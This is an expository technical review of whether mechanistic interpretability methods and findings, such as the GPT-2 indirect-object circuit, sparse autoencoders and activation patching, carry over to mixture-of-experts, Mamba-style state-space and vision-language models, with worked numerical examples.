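# Whether mechanistic interpretability results transfer to mixture-of-experts, state-space and multimodal models

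## What transfer means and which methods are at issue

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the quantities it computes between input and output and working out which of them produce a given behaviour. For language models, most of this work concerns dense transformers, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through all the weights of every layer. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have developed and tested its methods predominantly on transformers that produce text one token at a time. Many newer models are built differently. Some send each token through a small selection of sub-networks, some replace much of the transformer's attention with a running memory, and many accept images. The question is what researchers can conclude about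 these models from an analysis validated on a small dense transformer.

Interpretability research has moved between architectures before. Circuit analysis began on convolutional networks, an older design for classifying images. Researchers kept the idea of a circuit when they turned to language models, but they built most of today's tools around the transformer's parts.

### The dense transformer and its best-known circuit

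A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and changes it only by adding its output. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, and an analyst can split that sum into its terms.

Two kinds of component update the vector at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors from the tokens so far, uses the matches to assign each token a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of the tokens' contents to the current position's vector. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each,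 and projects the result back. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Individual neurons are often poor units of explanation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They prefer to use features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to recognisable properties. They explain mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In one case, a clean car detector fed into a later layer where the car signal was spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.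 Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that mixed neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough neurons for their features.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a specified behaviour. Olah and colleagues used features as the components, while researchers studying language models often use whole attention heads. This choice affects transfer because a circuit made of attention heads cannot exist unchanged in a model without them.

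The standard example of a head-level circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their main measure is the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

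The circuit works by finding the repeated name and ruling it out. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it. At the second "John", induction heads use that information to locate the first. (Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern, so after A B … A they promote B.) Duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly. The induction and duplicate-token heads both leave a signal at the second "John" about where the name appeared before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and change the queries of the name-mover heads, so that these attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The other two classes are negative name-movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name-movers,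 which do little until someone disables the regular ones.

In tracing the circuit, Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the feed-forward layers intact throughout. In early checks, the model still performed well when they removed any single feed-forward layer except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first. The best-known circuit in a language model is therefore an account of attention, and it explains little about the feed-forward layers, which are the part that a mixture-of-experts model redesigns.

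Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. The model got 79.7% of them right, which left enough failures to compare with the successes. The 99.3% figure above is higher partly because it instead counts how often the right name scored higher than the wrong one.

### The methods

Probing is the simplest method. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from the model's activations, such as whether the repeated name in an IOI prompt came first or second. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise, so a common check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract the resulting accuracy from the original score.

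The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as though the network ended there. This ranks the candidate tokens at each layer, and on an IOI prompt one could look for the layer where "Mary" overtakes "John". The method assumes that middle layers encode information in the format the last layer uses, which is often untrue. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Neither method shows whether the decoded token is used in the computation.

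In steering, the researcher intervenes by adding a direction to the residual stream during a run and observes how the output changes. This works to the extent that the model represents the concept as a direction, which holds well for some concepts. For example, researchers have found a single direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal.

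Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how the model's behavior changes. Setting the contribution to zero is crude, because later layers may depend on its average value. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but discards the information about which name appears twice. Even careful ablation can mislead. When they ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over, so someone who ran only that experiment might conclude that the name-movers hardly mattered.

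In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and measures the effect:

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is some score of the output, such as the logit difference. Path patching restricts the swap to the route between two chosen components. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit backwards, from the output to the name-movers, from those to the S-inhibition heads, and so on.

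A large model has far too many connections to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient:

estimated effect ≈ (slope of M with respect to the activation) × (difference in the activation between the two runs)

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield an estimate for every connection. These estimates are linear approximations, so they can be wrong wherever the network responds nonlinearly to the change.

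Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to superposition. An encoder converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z that is nearly all zeros, and a decoder rebuilds h as a sum of dictionary entries weighted by z. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of z. Ideally, each entry then stands for one feature. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained dictionaries of 24,576 entries on vectors of 768 numbers, both for a transformer and for Mamba, a recurrent model. They could use the same method for both because it needs only activation vectors, whatever the architecture. But several dictionaries may rebuild the same activations equally well, so an SAE's features are one workable decomposition and not necessarily the one the model uses.

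An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a feed-forward layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input, so it describes the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers.

Attribution graphs build on these stand-ins. The analyst replaces every feed-forward layer with cross-layer transcoder features and computes, for one prompt, how strongly each active feature directly affects later features and the output. To make the totals match the real model exactly, the procedure freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and adds a correction for the remaining error. Without these adjustments, the reconstructions matched an 18-layer transformer's top prediction on only about half of the prompts. Because the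 attention patterns are frozen, the graph also omits any step that works by changing them. In the IOI circuit, for example, it leaves out how the S-inhibition heads decide between the two names by changing where the name-mover heads attend.

### Models with a different build

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps attention but splits its feed-forward layers into many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts, and only the top few run. Barez and colleagues cite models with 8 experts per layer and others with 256 or more. They also note that routing complicates patching, because a changed activation may send the token to different experts in later layers. The measured effect then combines the effects of the swapped information and the new route.

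A state-space model (SSM) carries information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of attending to each of those tokens. It updates the state at each token, so anything it needs later has to fit there. In Mamba, a widely studied example, the update depends on the input, so the model can retain one token while letting another fade. Each Mamba block also contains a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few just before it. The block performs the functions of both the attention and feed-forward layers, and Wang, Ge and colleagues remark that it has hardly any counterpart to the transformer's feed-forward neurons. Mamba does have a residual stream, so methods that need only that can be tried, but anything defined by a head's attention pattern, such as "name-mover", needs a new definition first.

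Hybrid models interleave recurrent layers with a few layers of ordinary attention. The recurrent layers often use linear attention, a simplified form of attention that summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size state.

Vision-language models (VLMs) receive images as well as text. An encoder converts the image into a series of vectors, which the model places among its text tokens and processes in the same layers. The rest of the model may be an ordinary transformer, but the input is different. A researcher can replace "Mary" with another name in a sentence without changing the other words, whereas changing one object in an image may alter many vectors at once.

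Models increasingly combine these departures from the dense transformer. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team, has 60 layers in 15 groups. Each group has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, followed by one layer of gated attention, and an MoE layer follows each of the four. That makes 45 recurrent layers and 15 attention layers. Every MoE layer has 512 experts, of which the router picks 10 for each token, while one more, shared by all tokens, always runs. The model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. It also has a vision encoder, and its developers used "early fusion", training on image and text tokens together.

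In this model, only 15 layers could contain a name-mover head like those in GPT-2's IOI circuit. The feed-forward computation around those heads changes from token to token, and a single layer can combine 10 of its 512 experts in roughly 3 × 10²⁰ ways. Evidence about experts alone, or about recurrence alone, covers only part of such a model.

### Three senses of transfer

The claim that interpretability "transfers" to a new architecture can mean any of three things. Method transfer means that researchers can run the technique on the new model and get an output. Faithfulness transfer means that the components the technique identifies in the new model actually produce the behaviour. Finding transfer means that the same feature or circuit exists in the new model.

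A method can transfer to a new model even when a finding does not carry over intact, as happened with GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the same family. Wang and colleagues made a preliminary analysis of it with the IOI task and, as in GPT-2 small, found a sparse set of heads that directly influence the output. But not all of those heads attended to the two names, which suggested to the researchers that their behaviour was more complex than that of the name-movers in the small model. They left for later work whether a full circuit for the medium model would be faithful.

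Method transfer is easy, because an SAE will return a dictionary for any set of vectors and a probe will return an accuracy. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a sufficiently complex mapping matched even an untrained, randomly initialised network to a chosen causal account of a task. Without a control, a successful run on a new architecture may therefore be due more to the method than to the model.

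Faithfulness is a matter of degree, so judging whether it transfers requires the original model's score for comparison. Wang and colleagues measured it by ablating everything outside their circuit and comparing the remaining logit difference with that of the whole model. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. They then applied a harder test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did for most choices of heads, but a search for the worst choices found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so a circuit that recovers 70% in an MoE model does not indicate that the method has failed there.

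A method can work in a new model even when a finding does not transfer. If patching in Mamba uncovered a different but causally accurate mechanism for IOI, that would be enough for an auditor who wanted to understand Mamba, though not for someone who hoped to reuse the GPT-2 circuit. A report that the same circuit exists in a new model can be trusted only as far as the method behind it is faithful.

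Published arguments sometimes conflate these claims. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matches SAE features between Mamba and Pythia, a family of open transformers, and finds their feature spaces almost completely aligned. It concludes that circuit analysis, causal tracing (a form of activation patching) and steering are likely to transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity". But shared features do not establish that these methods would be accurate, because two models can have features that are active on the same inputs while using them differently, or while one model does not use them at all. The larger Pythia dictionary also weakens the alignment result, as the paper acknowledges, because it gave each Mamba feature more chances of a good match.

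*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more careful on this point. It distinguishes shared features that are not causal from causal features that are not shared, and it reports differences even among transformers. The most effective intervention on a single attention head flipped the answer between 43% and 63% of the time in models where every head has its own keys and values, but only 20% of the time in models whose heads share keys and values in groups, a common efficiency measure in newer designs. The paper also measures how similarly different models represent the same inputs, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. Similarity was 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it. From this the paper predicts that findings about input processing, including induction heads, should generalise across architectures and that findings about reasoning in late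 layers probably will not. The prediction is plausible, but similarity scores cannot confirm it without a direct search for the circuits.

The universality hypothesis is the general form of finding transfer. It is the last of three "speculative claims" in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image classifiers, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also didn't accept correlated activity as sufficient evidence, because fur detectors and dog detectors are often active together but are different features. In their view, a proper demonstration would characterise features over several layers of several models and show that the same weights connect them. If the hypothesis were true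 in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak and strong versions of the universality hypothesis. The weak version is that models converge on the same algorithm, though they may encode it differently. The strong version adds that their internal representations converge. Recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version. Support for the strong version comes mostly from similarity scores, which recent studies have found fragile. The weak version is more useful to test on IOI in a model without attention heads. Mamba, for example, might detect the repeated name, suppress it and output the other one without containing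 anything like a name-mover head.

Universality can also fail along different axes. Wang, Ge and colleagues list training, model size, architecture, and language or modality, and they expect mechanisms in different architectures to be neither identical nor entirely different. The GPT-2 medium result concerns size, since the two GPT-2 models share a design but differ in the heads that write their answers. The absence of a circuit from Mamba, or from a model with experts, is therefore evidence about architecture only if the same circuit does appear in a second dense transformer of similar size and training.

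## What the equations of each architecture predict

Researchers can use an architecture's equations to predict part of what will transfer without running experiments. Each interpretability method assumes something about the model's structure, and the equations show whether a new architecture satisfies that assumption. Researchers can then tell that a method will run, and sometimes that its output will be wrong. The equations are much less useful for predicting whether findings transfer, because they do not determine which circuits a model learns in training.

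### Methods that need only a residual stream

Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and the logit lens all work on the vector at one token position. MoE models, Mamba, hybrids and vision-language models all have such a vector, so these methods should run on them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call the additive structure of the residual stream the key property behind attribution methods. An MoE layer preserves this structure because its feed-forward update is also a sum, g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is its routing weight, which is zero for every unselected expert. An analyst can therefore multiply a single expert's term by the unembedding matrix to see which words that expert promotes. A Mamba block also adds its output to its input, so an analyst can separate each block's contribution in the same way.

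A method can run on a model without giving valid results. The logit lens, for example, relies on middle layers sharing the last layer's format, which the equations don't guarantee for any of these models.

Other methods make more assumptions about the architecture. Attention analysis requires a matrix of weights between tokens, which Mamba never explicitly computes. Neuron-level circuits are easiest to define when the same neurons process every token, but an MoE layer routes different tokens to different experts. Gradient estimates require the output to respond smoothly to small changes, and it can jump when a small change switches which expert a token is routed to. In vision-language models, the difficulty comes from the input.

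### Unrolling a state-space layer

Mamba processes each channel, roughly one coordinate of a widened copy of the residual stream, with the same pair of equations:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t, h_t is its state (a short list of numbers) and y_t is its output. A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B_t how the input enters the state, and C_t how the layer computes the output from the state. Mamba computes all three from the tokens. In earlier state-space models they were constants, so the layer mixed tokens in the same proportions for every input.

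Starting from an empty state and substituting the first equation into itself gives, for the third token,

y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

The output is a weighted sum over the tokens so far, like an attention head's output. Suppose the state is a single number, C_3 is 0.5, and the other quantities are as follows.

| Token | Input x | A | B | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
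| 1 | 4 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 1.6 |

The recurrence gives y_3 = 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The unrolled form gives weights of 0.225, 0.9 and −0.5 on the three tokens, and 0.225 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 is also 0.8, because the unrolling is exact.

The example also shows why patching the state cannot isolate one token's contribution. After the second token the state is 4. Each token contributed 2, but that split cannot be recovered from the total. In a transformer, a researcher can replace what later tokens read from "Mary" without changing what they read from "John". Copying a recurrent state from one run to another replaces everything the channel has retained up to that point. Barez and colleagues list tracing causal effects across state updates among the questions that earlier work on transformers never had to address.

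### Hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, generalised this unrolling. The weight that position t places on an earlier token j is

weight(t, j) = C_t (A_t × … × A_(j+1)) B_j

They collect these weights into a "hidden attention" matrix, in which C_t acts as a query and B_j as a key. The product between them has no counterpart in ordinary attention. It contains a factor for every token after j, so a token in between can reduce the weight on an earlier one to 0. If A_2 were 0 in the example, the weight on the first token would fall from 0.225 to 0, even though the first and third tokens were unchanged. In softmax attention, an intervening token can only take a share of the total weight, without changing the ratio between the other tokens' weights.

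Softmax makes a head's attention weights positive and makes them add up to one. Mamba has no softmax, and the weights in the example add up to 0.625, with one of them negative, because B and C are linear functions of the input and can take either sign. A weight of −0.5 affects the output as strongly as a weight of 0.5, in the opposite direction, so "attends to" loses some of its usual meaning. Ali and colleagues found that plots of Mamba's matrices look much like a transformer's, with links between distant tokens appearing in deeper layers. But they plotted rescaled absolute values, so the plots show a similarity in the size of the weights and omit their signs.

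Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer. A transformer layer has one per head, while a Mamba layer has one per channel, and each of these is a sum of N matrices, one for each number in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a transformer with 3 heads per layer, a ratio of 128 before multiplying by N. With 16 numbers per state the ratio would be about 2,000, in line with their figure of three orders of magnitude. The matrices are far from independent, since all the channels in a layer share the same queries and keys and differ only in how strongly they write and how quickly they forget. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get one map per layer. This is risky with signed weights, because 0.9 in one channel and −0.9 in another average to zero even though both carry the token forward.

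Ali and colleagues' test of these maps gave mixed results. They ranked an image's patches by relevance, blacked them out in order, and measured the remaining accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should collapse when the most relevant patches are removed first and hold up when the least relevant are removed first. Mamba's raw hidden attention did better than a transformer's raw attention on the first test (17.3% accuracy, averaged over the removal, against 20.7%) but worse on the second (34.0% against 40.8%). They suggest that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would explain both differences even if the maps were equally good.

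### The gate and the short convolution

The hidden attention matrix covers only the recurrence, which is one part of the Mamba block. The short convolution acts before the recurrence, and after it a gate, computed from the current token, multiplies the result. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, put all the steps into one matrix:

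H = gate × hidden attention × activation × convolution

Both additions can change how we interpret the three-token example. Suppose that each input x is the current token's value plus half of the previous one's. The second token's input then contains some of the first token, so the total weight on the first token is 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.675, three times what the hidden attention alone shows. The second token's weight drops from 0.9 to 0.65. If the gate at the third position is 0.1, all these weights shrink tenfold, and even a strong pattern in the hidden attention contributes very little to the output. Wolf and colleagues report that maps from the full matrix outperform those from the recurrence alone on both images and text.

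The convolution also suggests a specific way Mamba's circuits could differ from GPT-2's. It moves information forward one position by default, so Mamba does not need to learn a separate component for the step that previous-token heads perform in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

The matrix form lets researchers adapt attention knockout, an experiment in which they block one token from reading another and check whether the answer gets worse. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used the link to attention to do this in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes such experiments as difficult in Mamba and instead blocks a token's information from reaching any later token. This coarser method also alters the states at all the positions in between, so it does not isolate the effect of a single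 connection.

### Heads in Mamba-2 and writes in DeltaNet

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, is easier to compare with a transformer. It groups the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and gives each head a single forgetting factor a_t. One head's weights are then

weight(t, j) = (a_t × … × a_(j+1)) × (C_t · B_j)

All the channels of a head share this matrix, so the head replaces the channel as the natural unit of analysis. In the original Mamba, each channel amounts to a head of size 1. Changing the shared a_t changes the memory of the whole head, so this intervention cannot isolate a single channel.

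Mamba-2 heads are less independent than GPT-2 heads. Each GPT-2 head has its own queries and keys, so heads in the same layer can attend to different things. In the standard Mamba-2 layer, all heads share B and C, so C_t · B_j is the same for all of them. If one head matches the second "John" to the first, every head in that layer does, and they differ only in the strength of the match, how fast it fades and what information they carry. One head therefore can't detect duplicate names while another in the same layer finds the remaining name, unless groups of heads have their own B and C, as in some versions.

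The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 use a different rule, Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix S that stores values v under keys k. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) sets the related designs side by side:

- Linear attention: S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ
- Mamba-2: S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ
- Gated DeltaNet: S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The bracket in the last rule is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. The layer writes only this correction, scaled by β_t. In the paper's small example of the problem this addresses, a memory stores "No" under one key and "Yes" under two others, and the two "Yes" keys add up to the "No" key. Plain linear attention ends up with equal amounts of "Yes" and "No" under a single direction and gets two of the three look-ups wrong. Either decay or correction alone can reduce that to one. The correction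 makes the unrolling more complicated for an analyst, because a later write under a similar key erases part of an earlier one. A token's weight therefore depends on how its key compares with every later key.

Gradient-based attribution is less reliable as a result. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that masking a word changes the values, keys, queries and gates of a Gated DeltaNet layer together, and that derivatives from the original run generally cannot reconstruct the total effect. They run the model with and without the masked words and replace each derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input between the two runs. The words' contributions then add up exactly to the measured difference. On Qwen3.5-9B, the method outperformed FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion test and on 12 by another. When two quantities change at once, however, Liang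 and colleagues split their joint effect equally. This is a reasonable convention, but getting the total exactly right does not show that each word's share is right.

### Routing and the jump in the output

In an MoE layer, the neurons that process one token may not run for the next. Herbst and colleagues therefore had to train each expert's probe only on tokens routed to that expert, and they acknowledge that the router had already coarsely filtered those tokens. Replacing an expert's output with its average raises a similar problem, because the average over the tokens that use the expert differs from the average over all tokens, most of which skip it.

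Transcoders are useful partly because they have many more features than the layer has neurons. They may add less to an MoE layer, whose experts together have so many neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count 131,584 neurons in one MoE layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and say a transcoder for such a model usually has 262,144 features. That is about two features per neuron, enough for one to represent positive activations and the other negative ones, so even a perfect transcoder might just copy the layer. The transcoder they trained on such a layer did worse than a copy would, and only about a quarter of the neurons had a matching feature.

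Smoothness fails because of the way the router selects. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write the usual top-k gate as

g_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over the k selected experts), if expert i is among the k highest scores

g_i = 0 otherwise

where each score z_i is a linear function of the input. As long as the same experts stay selected, the output varies smoothly. At a tie between the k-th and the (k+1)-th score, it jumps.

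Suppose a router picks the two highest-scoring of three experts. Their scores are 2.00, 1.00 and 0.99, and their outputs, measured as a push towards "Mary" over "John", are +1, +3 and −3. The router picks the first two experts with weights 0.731 and 0.269, so the layer's output is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 3 = 1.54. If a patch raises only the third score, by 0.02 to 1.01, the third expert replaces the second, the weights become 0.729 and 0.271, and the output falls to 0.729 × 1 − 0.271 × 3 = −0.08, which no longer favours "Mary".

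Before the patch, the third expert's weight was exactly zero, and a very small change in its score would have left it at zero. The gradient of the output with respect to that score is therefore zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, although the true effect is −1.62. Activation patching would measure the −1.62 correctly, but this effect comes from changing experts, and a researcher who did not record the routing might attribute it to the patched information.

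How often this matters depends on the margin between the scores of the last selected expert and the first rejected one (*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). If no score moves by more than half the margin, the selection cannot change, so researchers can check after any patch whether it changed the selection. *L2R* (2026) reports a test in which small random noise at the input of an ordinary linear router left the top expert unchanged 97.4% of the time. If the same rate held independently at each of 60 layers, only about one token in five would keep its top expert at every layer. Experiments are needed to measure the errors that such switches cause in practice.

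The jump in output when the top-k rule switches experts is a design choice. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces that rule with a function that brings each expert's weight down to zero before the expert switches off, which makes the output continuous. Tran Huu and colleagues object that this requires training the router from scratch. They propose blending in experts that narrowly miss selection, which can be done in existing models. An analyst who smoothed a released model this way would get usable gradients, but for a slightly different model from the one in use.

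The number of possible routes also multiplies with depth. With 8 experts per layer and 2 active, a token can take 28 routes through one layer, 784 through two and about 2 × 10⁴⁶ through 32. For Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the number of routes through all 60 layers has more than 1,200 digits. Real routers use only a tiny fraction of these routes, but different prompts can still take different ones. The IOI circuit is an average over many thousands of prompts that all pass through the same components. In an MoE model, the experts in a circuit may not run on the next prompt, so researchers must either restrict the circuit to prompts that share a route or describe it at a level above the single expert.

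### Image tokens have no vocabulary

A text prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and each occurrence of "Mary" starts out as the same vector. For an image, an encoder produces vectors for patches of the picture, and a projector, usually a small network, converts them to the width of the language model's residual stream. The resulting vectors are continuous, so they need not match the vector of any token in the vocabulary.

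Activation patching needs a second prompt that differs from the original in one controlled respect, which is harder to produce for images than for text. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents the colour of a red cup pictured beside a dog. The image has no token for "red" that could be swapped for "blue". The researcher can repaint the cup and encode the picture again, but the cup covers several patches and many encoders mix information between patches, so the vectors for the dog may change too. Overwriting only the cup's vectors with noise or an average keeps the others fixed, but may give the model inputs that no real picture would produce. With either method, the measured effect includes more than the colour. An advantage of continuous inputs is that a small step along a gradient is a meaningful change to an image, which is not true of text because there are no intermediate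 words between "Mary" and "John".

The logit lens runs at image positions, but it has a related problem because the unembedding matrix contains only the text vocabulary. A result of "cup" is informative, but if the lens returns a comma, the model may still represent the cup in a form that no word matches. A model that only writes text is usually not trained to predict the next image vector, so there is less reason to expect image positions to use the output format at all.

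### What attribution graphs must hold fixed

Attribution graphs depend on several of these assumptions. They require every nonlinear step outside the transcoders to stay fixed, which in a dense transformer means the attention patterns and normalisation factors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting limitation with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph contains an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that an induction head made this link by attending to whatever had followed "Aunt" before. The paper reports many cases like this, in which the graphs were "essentially useless". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them.

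In an MoE model, an analyst who keeps the experts separate has to freeze the router's selection and its weights too. The graph then shows what the chosen experts did but not why the router chose them. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from the neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, in which every layer has one shared expert that always runs and 128 routed experts. Over 23 prompts, the routed experts accounted for less than half of the influence in most layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that the routed experts may really matter less there, or that the result may come from how they formulated the graphs. The router's choices may be easier to explain than attention, because router scores are linear in the layer's input, while an attention score depends on pairs of features. One could therefore split the gap between a chosen expert's score and a rejected expert's score into contributions from earlier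 features.

Mamba loses the most when an analyst makes its layers linear, because this requires freezing A, B, C, the gate, the activation after the convolution and the normalisation. Together these determine what the model stores, forgets and reads out, which is most of what one would want explained. Mamba also has hardly any feed-forward neurons for a transcoder to replace, so the frozen model would be one long linear sum with no features. The analyst would have to get features from another source, such as SAEs on the residual stream.

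Hybrids combine both problems. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear-attention layers in hybrids help build the query that the softmax layers then use to look up information. A graph with frozen attention patterns would include the look-up but leave out the linear-attention layers' contribution to the query. In Qwen3.5, a gate also scales the output of each head in the softmax layers, so the attention pattern alone does not show how much a head writes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that such a gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

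For vision-language models, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes the same quantities as in text. Its graphs have nodes for token embeddings, active transcoder features and output scores, so an image enters as finished vectors and the graph leaves out the encoder's computation. The paper uses a separate transcoder for each layer. In the dense text model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, these simpler transcoders accounted for much less of the graphs' influence than cross-layer transcoders (a score of 0.37 against 0.61), so a weak graph in a vision-language model may reflect the choice of transcoder as much as the images.

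The table compares each method's main assumption with the three departures from the dense text transformer. A hybrid model's recurrent layers have the problems listed in the state-space column. If the model also has experts, the problems in the MoE column apply too.

| Method | Main assumption | Mixture-of-experts | State-space (Mamba) | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, SAEs, steering | A vector at each token position | Met; inside an expert, only for tokens routed there | Met by the residual stream | Met |
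| Logit lens | Middle layers share the output format | Runs, even expert by expert | Runs block by block | Runs, but image positions have no vocabulary |
| Attention patterns and knockout | A matrix of positive weights for each head | Met | Needs hidden attention, with signs, gate and convolution | Met in a transformer language model |
| Neuron circuits, transcoders | The same feed-forward neurons for every token | Not met; neurons change with the route | Hardly any such neurons | Met |
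| Activation patching | Two prompts that differ in one respect | Runs; the effect includes any change of experts | Runs; a patched state replaces the memory of all earlier tokens | Hard to build such a pair from images |
| Attribution patching | A smooth, nearly linear response | Fails where a patch changes the experts | Smooth, but many quantities change together | Smooth, but still needs the pair |
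| Attribution graphs | Nonlinear steps outside the transcoders can stay fixed | Must also fix the router's choices and weights | Must fix A, B, C, gate and activation | Starts at the image vectors and omits the encoder |

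## Small models trained from scratch on known tasks

Researchers cannot tell from an architecture's equations which circuits a model will learn, but they can find out by training small models on tasks whose solutions they already know. They can add or remove one component, retrain, and attribute any change in the mechanism to that component. This is rarely possible with released models, which differ in data, size and training as well as architecture. However, a model trained on one artificial task may learn a mechanism that a large language model never uses.

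### Superposition in a layer of experts

The model for much of this work is a tiny network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used to produce superposition on purpose. It compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Each column of W is the direction the network uses to represent one feature. The column's length is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it doesn't.

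Suppose a network has one dimension for two features. It can store just one of them, or it can store both by pointing them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network (with b at zero) recovers both values. If x₂ is 0.5 instead, h is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Sharing therefore helps only if the features rarely occur together. When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance, they found sharp boundaries between the regions where the network ignored that feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it in superposition. They called this a phase change, by analogy with physics.

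Elhage and colleagues also predicted that MoE models would have less superposition. A dense layer computes every neuron for every input, so giving a rare feature its own neuron wastes computation. An MoE layer can skip that neuron for most inputs.

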